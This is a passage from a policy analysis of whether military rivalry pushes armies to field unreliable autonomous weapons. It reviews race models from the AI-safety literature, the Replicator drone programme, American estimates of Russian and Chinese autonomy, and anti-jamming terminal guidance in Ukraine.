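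Israel fielded the Harpy, which makes it less likely that Tacit Rainbow failed because armed forces would not accept a weapon of this kind. Israel had a strong reason to want one because it had fought neighbours with Soviet-made air defences, and sales abroad gave IAI a reason to build it that was unrelated to Israel's rivals. Air-defence radars give off distinctive signals and few civilians own one, so searching for them is less risky than searching for trucks. Israel's decision to field the Harpy does not show that the weapon was insufficiently reliable.

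Britain's Brimstone, an anti-tank missile that entered service in 2005, had a radar seeker that could search for vehicles after launch. A few years later the Royal Air Force added a laser mode so that a crew could mark one vehicle. The usual explanation is that the rules in Iraq and Afghanistan required a person to pick each target, which kept crews from using the first version freely. If this is right, Brimstone is better evidence of a demand for control than any of the American cancellations, because Britain had already paid for a working missile. But Britain's opponents in those wars had no tanks or modern air defences, so crews usually had time to choose a target and lost little by doing so.

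### What the end of the Cold War explains

The Soviet Union was collapsing when Cheney cancelled Tacit Rainbow, and it no longer existed when the Navy withdrew the anti-ship Tomahawk. Proponents of the race argument can say that the American military became more careful because it no longer had to hurry, while those who favor the reliability argument can say that it rejected weapons that did not work well enough, as it would have in any decade.

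In the decision model from the first section, if coming second means losing 30 points instead of 90, waiting is better even when the rival is certain to go first. A military that cares a great deal about reliability and one that cares only moderately will therefore both wait once the rivalry has faded, so the timing does not show how much a military cared about reliability.

A better test of the reliability argument would be a case where a military refused a working autonomous weapon while facing an equally strong rival. None of the four American cases meets this description. Tacit Rainbow did not work, and officials dropped BAT and LOCAAS when the United States had no equally strong rival. During the Cold War the Navy fielded the anti-ship Tomahawk despite its targeting problem. In 1979 it also fielded CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that listened for submarines and released a homing torpedo at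 them with no further human decision.

CAPTOR is weak evidence of recklessness, because the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines could avoid the minefield. Scharre names undersea as one environment where armed forces could already use autonomous weapons lawfully, because there are no civilians there. The Tomahawk is better evidence for the race argument, because the Navy kept it in the fleet through the last decade of the Cold War although it might hit neutral ships. But nobody knows whether captains would have fired it at long range, since the United States did not go to war with the Soviet Union.

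The anti-ship Tomahawk also returned. The Navy started planning a new version in 2017, when American officials were again worried about a large rival navy, this time China's. The newer Tomahawks have a satellite link that lets people retarget them in flight, so this version can rely less on its own search than the 1982 version did. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, wanted 16 test flights and warned that a quick assessment alone would not justify fielding the missile beyond an initial capability. Even if all 16 flights succeeded, the results would be consistent with a failure rate of about one in six.

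## The race-to-the-bottom argument applied to military AI, 2013 to 2026

Around 2017, some American analysts began to warn that rivalry over AI would lead militaries to cut testing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already presented a formal version of this warning, modelling several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The paper suggested that the same reasoning would apply to other technologies that give a large advantage to whoever develops them first.

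### A race between two teams

In the model, each team has a capability between zero and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety, builds the AI. The AI works with a probability equal to that team's level of safety, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

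A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, 1 − e points if a rival's AI works, and 0 points if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The variable e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, the teams do not care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects 0.5 points. If one team cuts its safety to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, which adds about 0.01 points to its expected score. The cut also adds a 1% risk of disaster to the half of races that the team would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005 points. The team therefore gains about 0.005 points overall, and its rival has the same incentive to cut safety.

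Both teams keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.5, where the AI works only half the time. Another cut of 0.01 would still raise a team's chance of winning by one percentage point, but that is now worth only 0.005 points, which no longer exceeds what the team would lose from the added risk. Half of these races end in disaster, and each team expects 0.25 points, half of what it would get if both stayed completely safe.

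These teams know that no outcome is worse for them than a disaster, but they cut safety because losing is just as bad and cutting safety makes losing less likely. A military could likewise value reliability highly and still give up some of it if it thought that falling behind was nearly as bad as a failure.

When no team knows anyone's capability, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability, or everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

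| Case | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer. So does a higher µ, because capability then counts for more and cutting safety brings a smaller advantage.

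In the model, the race is more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capability than when they know neither. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety more than a strong team does. If everyone's capability is public, the leader keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, because the other team could not overtake it even by dropping every precaution. The race is therefore safe when the lead is large and very dangerous when the teams are close.

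The model fits military autonomy only loosely. Its teams compete for a single prize and the result is final, while an army that fields new guidance software a month after its enemy usually gets another chance. The model also assumes that every cut in safety helps a team win, but a weapon with untested software may miss its target.

### Danzig and Scharre

In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, argued that the American military would at times lose control of what it creates. He expected complex new technologies to lead to accidents, sabotage and unintended behaviour. Deterring attacks, the usual justification for staying ahead, does not prevent accidents. Rivals also tend to acquire a new technology soon after its inventor, and Danzig expected them to have lower safety standards and less money for safety.

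Under this argument, the danger can grow even if nobody cuts corners, because a military that tested everything it could would still invent things that others copy. Danzig also thought that keeping a person in the loop brought little benefit, and that this benefit was shrinking. He wanted the Pentagon to design systems that fail less badly and to help its opponents avoid accidents, for example through agreed reporting systems. His forecast is hard to check because he thought nobody could reliably estimate the risks.

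In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre cites Danzig rather than Armstrong and colleagues for the claim that competition may make militaries accept more risk. He begins by denying that there is an AI arms race, because he sees AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon that states can count and stockpile. He also uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormally fast growth in military spending by rivals reacting to each other. Normal growth was 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race was above 10%.

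Bloomberg Government estimated American military spending on AI research at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of the defence budget. Wallace's test concerns the growth of spending rather than its size. But Scharre's conclusion was right for that year, because even doubling the $5 billion would have added less than 1% to the defence budget.

Scharre argues that military competition can harm states even if they spend little on it. One danger is that war becomes too fast for people to control. In 2016, Robert Work asked how the United States should respond if its rivals' machines could "make decisions faster, even if they're bad". A commander might want such a machine, although it makes worse decisions than a person, because the person's better decision could come too late to be useful. Work later argued that the American military gives up weapons it judges too risky.

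The other danger is a race to the bottom on testing. Scharre notes that machine learning fails in unfamiliar ways that are hard to test for, and that militaries already tolerate accidents and sometimes skip tests to stay on schedule. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 American service members, and accidents of all kinds caused nearly a third of deaths in the armed forces. Scharre concludes that militaries trying to field AI before a rival may accept still more risk, especially in wartime.

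Scharre's main evidence that militaries skip tests is the V-22 Osprey. Four crashes during its development killed 30 people, and the programme continued. He says that 33 of 103 tests were carried out. He attributes this figure to a Government Accountability Office investigation, which he knows through reports in *Wired* and the *Washington Post*. The other 70 tests had been planned, so the danger they concerned was already known.

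The V-22 is good evidence that a military's wish for working equipment is not enough to protect its own people. The 19 people who died in the crash of April 2000 had every reason to want the tests, but other people decided the schedule. The case does little to show that rivalry makes matters worse, because the Soviet Union had been gone for more than eight years and the programme manager blamed a funding deadline. Scharre offers no case of a military that fielded unreliable AI because of a rival, and says only that this "could" happen.

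He also concedes that military equipment is often tougher than its civilian equivalent because armed forces want it to survive rough conditions, even if that makes it larger, heavier and harder to use. He thinks militaries might manage AI more or less satisfactorily if they were not competing.

### Leaders, laggards and secrecy

Scharre does not say whether the leading or the trailing side is more likely to cut corners. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) examines this with a model of two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period a state can wait or deploy what it has. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster for both states. A state that learns more can get the same performance at a lower risk, and at the highest level of knowledge the technology is safe.

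A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why a state that is behind might gamble. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and a 50% chance of losing. The harm to the state is 1 from a disaster and e from losing. Deploying is the better choice if e is above 0.2 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2), or 0.4. If its technology is so poor that it has only a 5% chance of winning, with the same chance of disaster, e must be above 0.8.

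Stafford and colleagues find a similar pattern. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard deploys early at high risk. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the laggard can compete using a version it understands better. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. The leader may also deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

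They also tried a version in which a disaster mainly harms the state that caused it. This is closer to the situation Horowitz describes, in which soldiers die if their own weapon fails. Their example is the American military's rapid move from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people, a figure they take from Danzig. The main results stayed the same. In this version, a state no longer needs to deploy to stop a rival's disaster, but it still wants to avoid losing.

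Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous, because states then deploy versions they would otherwise have held back. In one example with low enmity, both sides always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries a risk of disaster below about 17%. Above about 20%, neither deploys its most powerful version until it is safe. Engineers who reduced the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely. Stafford and colleagues suggest that fully autonomous weapons could become dangerous in this way if partial improvements persuade governments that the weapons are safe enough.

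Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, reconsider whether states are safer if they know how far their rivals have got. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the lower-scoring state a chance by adding a number m, which they call decisiveness. With two states, the leader wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead)), where the lead is the difference between their scores. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1 and 98% if m is 20.

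More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety changes the result. States compete less when they learn that they are far apart in capability, but may cut safety drastically if they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making every state's capability public is safer than letting each know only its own, except in highly decisive races.

Their result probably suits most military autonomy better than the 2013 model does, because slightly better software rarely decides a war. But it does not fit the missile gap very well, because the United States kept adding missiles after learning it was far ahead.

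Both papers use the Manhattan Project as an illustration. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and the American government went ahead partly because it feared a German bomb. But the physicists calculated the risk before the first test and found this improbable. Rivalry made them hurry, but the example does not show that it made them skip the most important check.

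### People in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran a small race with volunteers, since nobody can run such an experiment on great powers. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each person played a company racing against one other player. In every round, players chose either Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and paid more. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

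The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a nine-round race under the 60% maximum, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the race with a setback risk of about 7% and expects 103 units. If both always choose Unsafe, they tie again but expect only about 27 units each.

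Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely under the 90% maximum than under the 60% one, but from the second round on, both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured in an earlier task, did not predict their choices. The researchers later added the group with a 10% maximum, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a modest difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

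They then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The strongest was that players copied each other. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe (the chance of choosing Unsafe divided by the chance of choosing Safe) were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe as after a Safe choice. In a type of analysis they had planned in advance, the association was weaker and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

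The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is even weaker. After rounds in which both players chose Safe, each additional step a player was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After rounds in which the player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, the estimates are reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe. This may be because earlier Unsafe choices had put them ahead.

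The experiment also cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition, because every player had a rival and there was no comparison group of people working alone. The stakes were a few pounds, and a setback harmed only the person who had taken the risk. At most, the results suggest that people who see a competitor take a risk are more likely to take it themselves. British leaders did something similar in 1915, when they approved gas attacks after Germany had carried them out.

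### Horowitz's case for the other side

All of these models assume that a competitor can gain an advantage by giving up some safety. If Horowitz is right that an unsafe weapon is an ineffective one, that advantage is much smaller.

He is right about many faults, but safety and effectiveness sometimes conflict. For example, a torpedo safety device may also disable some good torpedoes. Testing also takes time, and the race argument requires only that an army prefer a worse weapon now to a better one later.

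Horowitz also argues that military institutions are conservative and slow to trust new equipment. Scharre thinks this picture is partly unfair, and points out that a slow organisation can still hurry at the wrong moment. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from first idea to first combat deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight, a decision the Pentagon's top acquisition official later called "acquisition malpractice".

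Horowitz worries more about decision aids than about weapons. These programs advise headquarters, for example by suggesting targets or predicting what an enemy will do, and he fears that senior staff will trust them too much. They are not autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definition, because a person still decides whether to attack. Stafford and colleagues describe a possible failure in which intelligence-analysis software wrongly concludes that an attack is imminent and recommends striking first.

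This worry fits the rest of his argument. A staff officer far from the fighting may never learn that the software's advice was wrong, so there is less pressure to demand something better, as there is when a weapon's mistakes mainly harm civilians.

### Wanting reliability and measuring it

Soldiers who want a reliable weapon still need a way to tell whether they have one. Scharre cites several official studies that doubted whether the Pentagon could tell this for AI. In 2017 the JASON group, which advises the Pentagon on science, called deep neural networks "immature as regards the 'illities'", meaning reliability, maintainability and similar qualities. The group wrote that it was unclear whether engineers could check such software the way they check other software. In 2019 the RAND Corporation found that the Pentagon's methods were "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of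 AI applications", particularly where lives depended on those applications.

These judgments are several years old. In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, ordered a new framework for testing AI and monitoring it in use. But better procedures cannot remove some of the difficulty, which is arithmetical.

To be 95% confident that a drone's software attacks the wrong vehicle no more than once in 500 flights, testers need about 1,500 flights without such a mistake. The result applies only to the conditions in which they flew, so they need about 7,500 flights to have the same confidence in each of desert, forest, snow, towns and farmland. They may have to begin again whenever programmers retrain the software or the enemy changes its camouflage.

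Soldiers in the field have the same problem. A unit that launches 200 of these drones has about a 67% chance of seeing no wrong attacks. If a hundred units each launch 200, about two-thirds of them can honestly report that they never saw the software make this mistake, although the army should expect about 40 wrong attacks in total. But if the drones also miss their targets four times in ten, every unit will notice within days.

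Users' desire for reliability therefore protects much better against mission failures than against unintended engagements. Even against mission failures, it can be slow to take effect. The Navy took about 21 months to correct the main faults of the Mark 14 torpedo.

War can help measure reliability. An army that launches thousands of drones and records where each one strikes could quickly collect 1,500 flights and learn more than it would on any test range. But it would discover mistakes by making them in combat, and it would need people to search the recordings for attacks that went wrong and report them. Scharre notes that organisations under pressure may come to misjudge their own risks, and gives the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 as an example.

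*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that teams know exactly how much safety they give up with each cut. Real planners do not, which weakens the race models as well as the reliability argument. They may take a larger risk than they intended without ever deciding that the race justified it. Cutting tests is especially tempting when planners know it will bring an earlier date but can only guess how much safety they will lose.

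If planners cannot measure their own systems' reliability well, they know even less about a rival's. Scharre wants states to share some information about how they test AI and to stop talking about an arms race. Revealing how capable their systems are, by contrast, could make a close race more dangerous. A state that believes its rival tests carefully has less reason to expect the rival to field AI first, and so less reason to hurry. In 2021, however, the National Security Commission on AI told Congress and the president that Russia and China would probably test AI systems less rigorously than the United States before fielding them.

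## Estimates of Russian and Chinese military autonomy, 2014 to 2026

The Commission's forecast that Russia and China would test less rigorously was one of several American estimates of how rivals were handling autonomy. If such an estimate overstates a rival's capabilities, planners may field a weapon early to match one that does not exist.

### How a high estimate leads to early fielding

The decision model from the first section, which uses invented numbers, shows how this could happen. In it, fielding now is worth 40 points and waiting is worth 85 − 90p, where p is the chance that the rival fields first.

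Suppose analysts know only that the rival has displayed a prototype and that one of its generals has praised it. They think the project is equally likely to be mostly for show, an ordinary programme or a crash programme, and they put p at 20%, 40% and 75% in those cases. The average is 45%, so waiting is worth 44.5 points, slightly more than fielding now. But a planner who uses the worst-case estimate of 75% values waiting at only 17.5 points and fields the weapon now.

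The rival's analysts notice the new programme, perhaps because its supporters have praised it in public. The analysts are now certain that their country will come second if it waits, which is worth −5 points, so it hurries too. Planners in the first country see this and conclude that the worst-case estimate was right.

This does not have to happen. Analysts may find better evidence, planners may use the average estimate, or the programme launched in response may buy more weapons without cutting tests.

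### Robert Work's warnings

In December 2015 Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, warned that Russia was preparing to fight with robots. *The Pentagon is Nervous about Russian and Chinese Killer Robots* (Defense One, 2015) reports that his main evidence was a remark by General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, that Russia might soon be able to create a complete robotic unit that could conduct operations on its own. Work added a "hypothesis" that authoritarian governments distrust people and will naturally prefer full automation. He based this on Soviet plans for a network of sensors and long-range weapons, which he said was going to be completely automated.

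This was weak evidence, because Gerasimov was describing a possibility and had reasons to make his army sound modern, much as Khrushchev had with his missiles. Leaders who distrust their officers may also distrust machines that nobody can supervise. The history of the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system for launching nuclear missiles after an attack is consistent with this. Journalists who interviewed people involved in it report that the Soviets considered a fully automatic version but decided to keep duty officers in the launch process.

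Five months later Work asked his question about rivals who "go to Terminators", but he did not propose that the United States do the same. At the same event he described the Third Offset, the Pentagon's programme for keeping its technological lead, as computers helping people to decide and crewed and uncrewed vehicles fighting together (DSIAC, *DOD's Third Offset Strategy*, 2016). That October he said of life-and-death decisions that "there will always be a man in the loop", in an interview quoted in *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'* (Perlongo, 2016). The Pentagon had begun the Third Offset in 2014, so his later warnings did not cause it.

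Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's top weapons buyer, warned in August 2016 that the United States might put itself at a disadvantage by insisting on human control if its enemies did not, according to a news report reposted by Hurst (2016) in *Should US Unleash War Robots?*. Army leaders replied that robots without human oversight would shoot civilians. American officials therefore disagreed about how to respond even when they rated the rival highly.

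The estimate may have had more effect on research budgets. The Pentagon asked for $1.7 billion for autonomy and $800 million for AI for the 2021 fiscal year, according to *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Konaev and colleagues read the 2020 budget documents of the armed services and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and found no mention of reliability, robustness or similar qualities in most of the research programmes on autonomy and AI. The documents were short and the projects were at an early stage, so engineers may have planned tests that were not listed. Konaev and colleagues expected many of the projects to fail or go unused, but also warned of "over-eager adoption".

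In April 2020, after he had left the Pentagon, Work told an audience at the think tank CNAS (2020) that operators' lack of trust was one of the things holding autonomy back. We would expect this if the reliability argument is right.

### What became of the Russian plans

Some Russian claims were specific enough to check. In October 2015 a manager at the maker of the Armata, Russia's newest tank, promised crewless prototypes within two years. The Russian defence ministry wanted 30% of its equipment to be robotic by 2025, according to an opinion column in The Washington Times (2015).

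In 2023, however, Russia was taking tanks designed in the 1940s and 1950s out of storage for its war in Ukraine, and soldiers still drove them. Whether Russia met the 30% goal is harder to judge. It now uses so many small drones that they may well make up more than 30% of its equipment if each counts as one item. Pilots steer most of these drones, though Russian forces have also used some with more autonomy. American officials who worried about robot tanks were right that uncrewed weapons would become important, but those weapons turned out to be drones rather than tanks.

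### The Commission's evidence

The National Security Commission on AI explained why it distrusted Russian and Chinese testing in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 report. Neither country had published anything like the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, and the Commission noted that their procedures were secret, "if they exist at all".

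Secrecy is poor evidence of carelessness because careful militaries keep secrets too. Suppose a careful Chinese military would have a 90% chance of hiding its testing rules and a careless one a 95% chance. If the two were considered equally likely at first, learning that the rules are secret would raise the probability of carelessness only from 50% to about 51%.

The Commission had better evidence about Russia. It cited a press article reporting that the ground robots with limited autonomy that Russia had sent to Syria performed badly. But Russia may have learned from the experience. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of the Russian military, explained in CNAS's *Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI* (2020) that Russian companies had started many projects on their own before the intervention in Syria, and that afterwards the defence ministry told them what it needed on the battlefield.

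The evidence about China consisted of its exports of armed drones with autonomous functions, including the Blowfish A3, which its maker advertised as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. The advertising does not show that the drone can do this, or how the Chinese military tests its own weapons.

The comparison with the United States was also awkward. The Commission thought existing Pentagon procedures could ensure safe and reliable weapons, but *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* points out that the same report called for "an entirely new type" of testing for AI.

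Even if the Commission was right, the United States would not necessarily have reason to hurry. A rival that tests less may field its weapon sooner, but the weapon will probably work less well. Suppose, in the decision model, that less testing raises the rival's chance of going first from 50% to 70% but cuts the US loss from coming second from 90 points to 50. Waiting is then worth 85 − 0.7 × 50 = 50 points, which is more than fielding now. If the loss stays at 90, waiting is worth only 22. Work asked about the second case, in which fast, bad decisions still beat slow, good ones.

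The Commission warned that pressure could lead states to field untested systems, and it wanted to discuss this danger with Russia and China. But it opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, partly because it thought Russian and Chinese promises would be empty. It also had practical objections, since states had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons and inspectors would have needed access to each state's code. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* criticised the Commission for turning distrust of rivals into a reason to race ahead, which is only partly fair given these practical objections.

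### What Chinese military writers say

Some Chinese military writers expect combat to reach a "singularity", the point at which its pace outstrips human decision-making. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* cites a 2016 article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College and *Battlefield Singularity*, a 2017 study by the American researcher Elsa Kania drawing on Chinese military writings. American writers were calling much the same thing "hyperwar" by 2017, so an analyst on either side could find alarming articles by the other.

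Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles about AI and warfare for a study published in 2024. Many of the Chinese experts who wrote them doubted that their military had the data, sensors and networks that AI would need, and they worried about whether commanders could trust it. These concerns resemble those of the Pentagon's advisers and do not fit Work's hypothesis that authoritarian states naturally prefer full automation.

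The journal articles are good evidence that Chinese officers have heard about the reliability problem, but weak evidence that anyone will delay a weapon because of it. The writers do not decide what to field, censors limit what they can publish, and an expert who lists obstacles may be asking for money to remove them.

Evidence of what China has fielded is thinner. In the early 2020s Scharre told Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons* that open sources showed no American or Chinese programme to develop a fully autonomous weapon, though secret ones might exist. He was talking about new programmes, since China had already bought the Harpy from Israel. In November 2025 The Washington Times (2025) described "historic strides" by China in deploying "massive numbers of autonomous drones", but it gave no figures and did not explain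 how autonomous the drones were.

### Replicator

The Pentagon's most prominent response to China was the Replicator programme. On 28 August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced that the United States would field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She wanted to overcome China's biggest advantage, which she described as "More ships. More missiles. More people", according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*.

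This differs from the missile gap because analysts can count Chinese ships. Hicks wanted autonomous drones because they seemed a quick way to match a larger force, and she did not claim that China was ahead in autonomy. How soon China might start a war, most likely over Taiwan, was uncertain. *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026), a history by two insiders published by Harvard's Belfer Center, describes the main motive as the urgent need to deter China, whose military is advancing rapidly.

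The drones were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that the Pentagon "tolerates a greater degree of risk of system loss" (Congressional Research Service, *DOD Replicator Initiative*, 2026). This openly lowers the standard for one kind of failure, which can make sense. Suppose, using invented hit rates, that a $100,000 drone hits its target nine times in ten and a $300 drone hits once in ten. Each hit then costs about $111,000 with the first and $3,000 with the second. The prices are roughly those that Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* gives for the Switchblade 600, which the Pentagon bought for Replicator, and for cheap Ukrainian drones. The comparison ignores range, and the Switchblade flies much farther.

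But the cheap drone misses nine times for every hit, and an armed drone that misses its target may hit something else. Tolerating the loss of drones is different from tolerating unintended engagements. The Pentagon did not relax its rules on unintended engagements for Replicator, and Hicks had signed the stricter 2023 edition of the directive on autonomy seven months earlier.

A witness told the House Armed Services Committee in October 2023 that there was little evidence that the Pentagon and industry could field thousands of systems on the Replicator program's schedule (*Outside Perspectives on DoD's Replicator Program*, 2023).

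Replicator's deadline passed in August 2025. T.S. Allen, who had run the first phase, said his team had delivered "hundreds of drones" and that thousands more were on contract, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). He had left earlier that summer, so his figure may not include the last deliveries. The Congressional Research Service also reported only hundreds, but it cited one former official, who may have been Allen. The exact target is classified, and some executives at companies that had contracts told The Washington Times they did not know it. Even so, the Pentagon probably missed its goal by a wide margin.

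Some of the delay came from unreliable equipment, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of a think tank critical of American military policy. Other systems were unfinished or existed only as a concept when the Pentagon chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones. In the summer of 2025 a software fault caused autonomous boats to collide in a test off California, and the Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million. Drone prototypes crashed, missed targets or failed to launch in exercises in Alaska. The boats and the Alaskan drones may not have belonged to Replicator, although the company whose contract was paused also worked on it.

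People involved in Replicator gave The Washington Times other explanations, including slow purchasing rules, start-ups that had only prototypes, wildfires in California and a new administration that treated the programme as a leftover from the previous one. Nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how much each contributed.

Replicator followed a rival's build-up, as the race argument predicts. Its haste shows mainly in the choice of unfinished designs. The publicly known faults appeared in trials and seem to have delayed drones or kept them out of service. Similarly, GAO found decades earlier that missile programs with schedules justified by the Soviet threat often delivered late. This partly supports the reliability argument, but the Pentagon has published nothing about how well the hundreds of delivered drones work.

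The Pentagon did not scale back its ambitions after missing Replicator's goal. It dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and moved the work to a new group with a budget of $225.9 million, according to an opinion article in Defense One, *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026). The $54 billion in the title is about 240 times that budget.

### Estimates that proved too high or too low

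A Chinese analyst who believed the 2023 announcement would have overestimated American deliveries by at least a factor of two, and perhaps ten. The Pentagon made the same mistake about its own programme, with full access to the contracts. Errors in the other direction are also common:

| Estimate | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| American view of Japan's torpedoes before 1943 | Captured Type 93s turned out to have a far longer range than American officers had assumed | Too low |
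| Joint American forecast of 1960: 140–200 Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961 | 4 launchers | Much too high |
| Western view of Soviet germ weapons in the 1980s | Defectors described a much larger programme from 1989 | Too low |
| Pentagon's 2023 forecast for Replicator: thousands of systems by August 2025 | Apparently hundreds | Too high |

These are famous cases, so they don't show how often estimates are wrong. They suggest that analysts overestimate a rival's weapons when it boasts about them and underestimate them when it hides them. Both errors are possible with autonomy, since governments advertise their drones but keep the software secret.

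Governments also have a reason to keep rivals uncertain about their capabilities. Hicks promised drones that would be "harder to plan for", according to The Washington Times. A rival that overestimates these drones may be less willing to attack, but it may also rush to field its own.

Purchasing records and captured or downed weapons could correct the estimates. In 2021 researchers at CSET examined nearly 350 AI-related contracts that the Chinese military and state-owned defence companies had awarded in 2020. Such records are better evidence than speeches because they show spending, but they leave out secret purchases and do not show whether the equipment works. Engineers can take apart a captured or downed weapon, but only after someone has used it.

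The Commission suggested that weapons could keep tamper-proof records of their actions, which inspectors could check if they suspected a violation. It also proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement that reduced dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* recommends costly signals, such as spending on test ranges and safety research, because a government that meant to skip testing would be less likely to fund them.

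Scharre told Harvard International Review that states could publish how they review new weapons for legality. He thought Russia and China should at least publicly promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, which neither had done. President Xi Jinping made that promise jointly with President Biden in November 2024, but it does not cover how China tests its drones.

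## Jamming and terminal guidance in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Analysts usually have to guess how well a rival's autonomous weapons work. But in Ukraine both armies launch thousands of drones a day, and each can watch many of them miss, mostly because of jamming. A pilot steers a first-person-view (FPV) drone through goggles that show the view from its camera. Jamming brings down at least half of these drones before they reach their targets, according to a Forbes article summarised in Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025).

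Ukraine has responded to jamming partly by fielding terminal guidance that people in its own drone industry describe as unfinished. Whether this guidance is insufficiently reliable depends on how well the drones would perform without it. To tell whether competition forced Ukraine to use it, we also need to know what other ways the army had to counter jamming.

### How the link breaks and the software takes over

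Russian forces use two kinds of jammers against drones, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and drone makers. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres. Larger, generator-powered jammers disrupt much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones, and hills or buildings can cut the signal even without jamming.

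A drone that loses its pilot's signal either falls to the ground or keeps flying straight, according to a July 2024 Reuters report carried by NDTV. A drone flying at 60 km/h takes 18 seconds to cross the last 300 metres. A truck travelling at 40 km/h moves 200 metres in that time, so a drone that flies straight will miss it.

Terminal guidance steers the drone during the final seconds of its flight. The pilot flies to the area and searches the video for a target as usual. In the system that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law showed CSIS, the pilot flips a switch when a truck appears in an enlarged part of the picture, a red square closes around the truck, and the software takes control. One algorithm follows the truck from frame to frame while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline. All of this happens on board, so a jammer can no longer interrupt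 it.

Another widely used system, VGI-9, lets the pilot adjust the drone's path while the link lasts, for example to aim at thinner armour. Its cruise control holds the drone's height, speed and direction through a jammed area, so the pilot may regain control on the other side.

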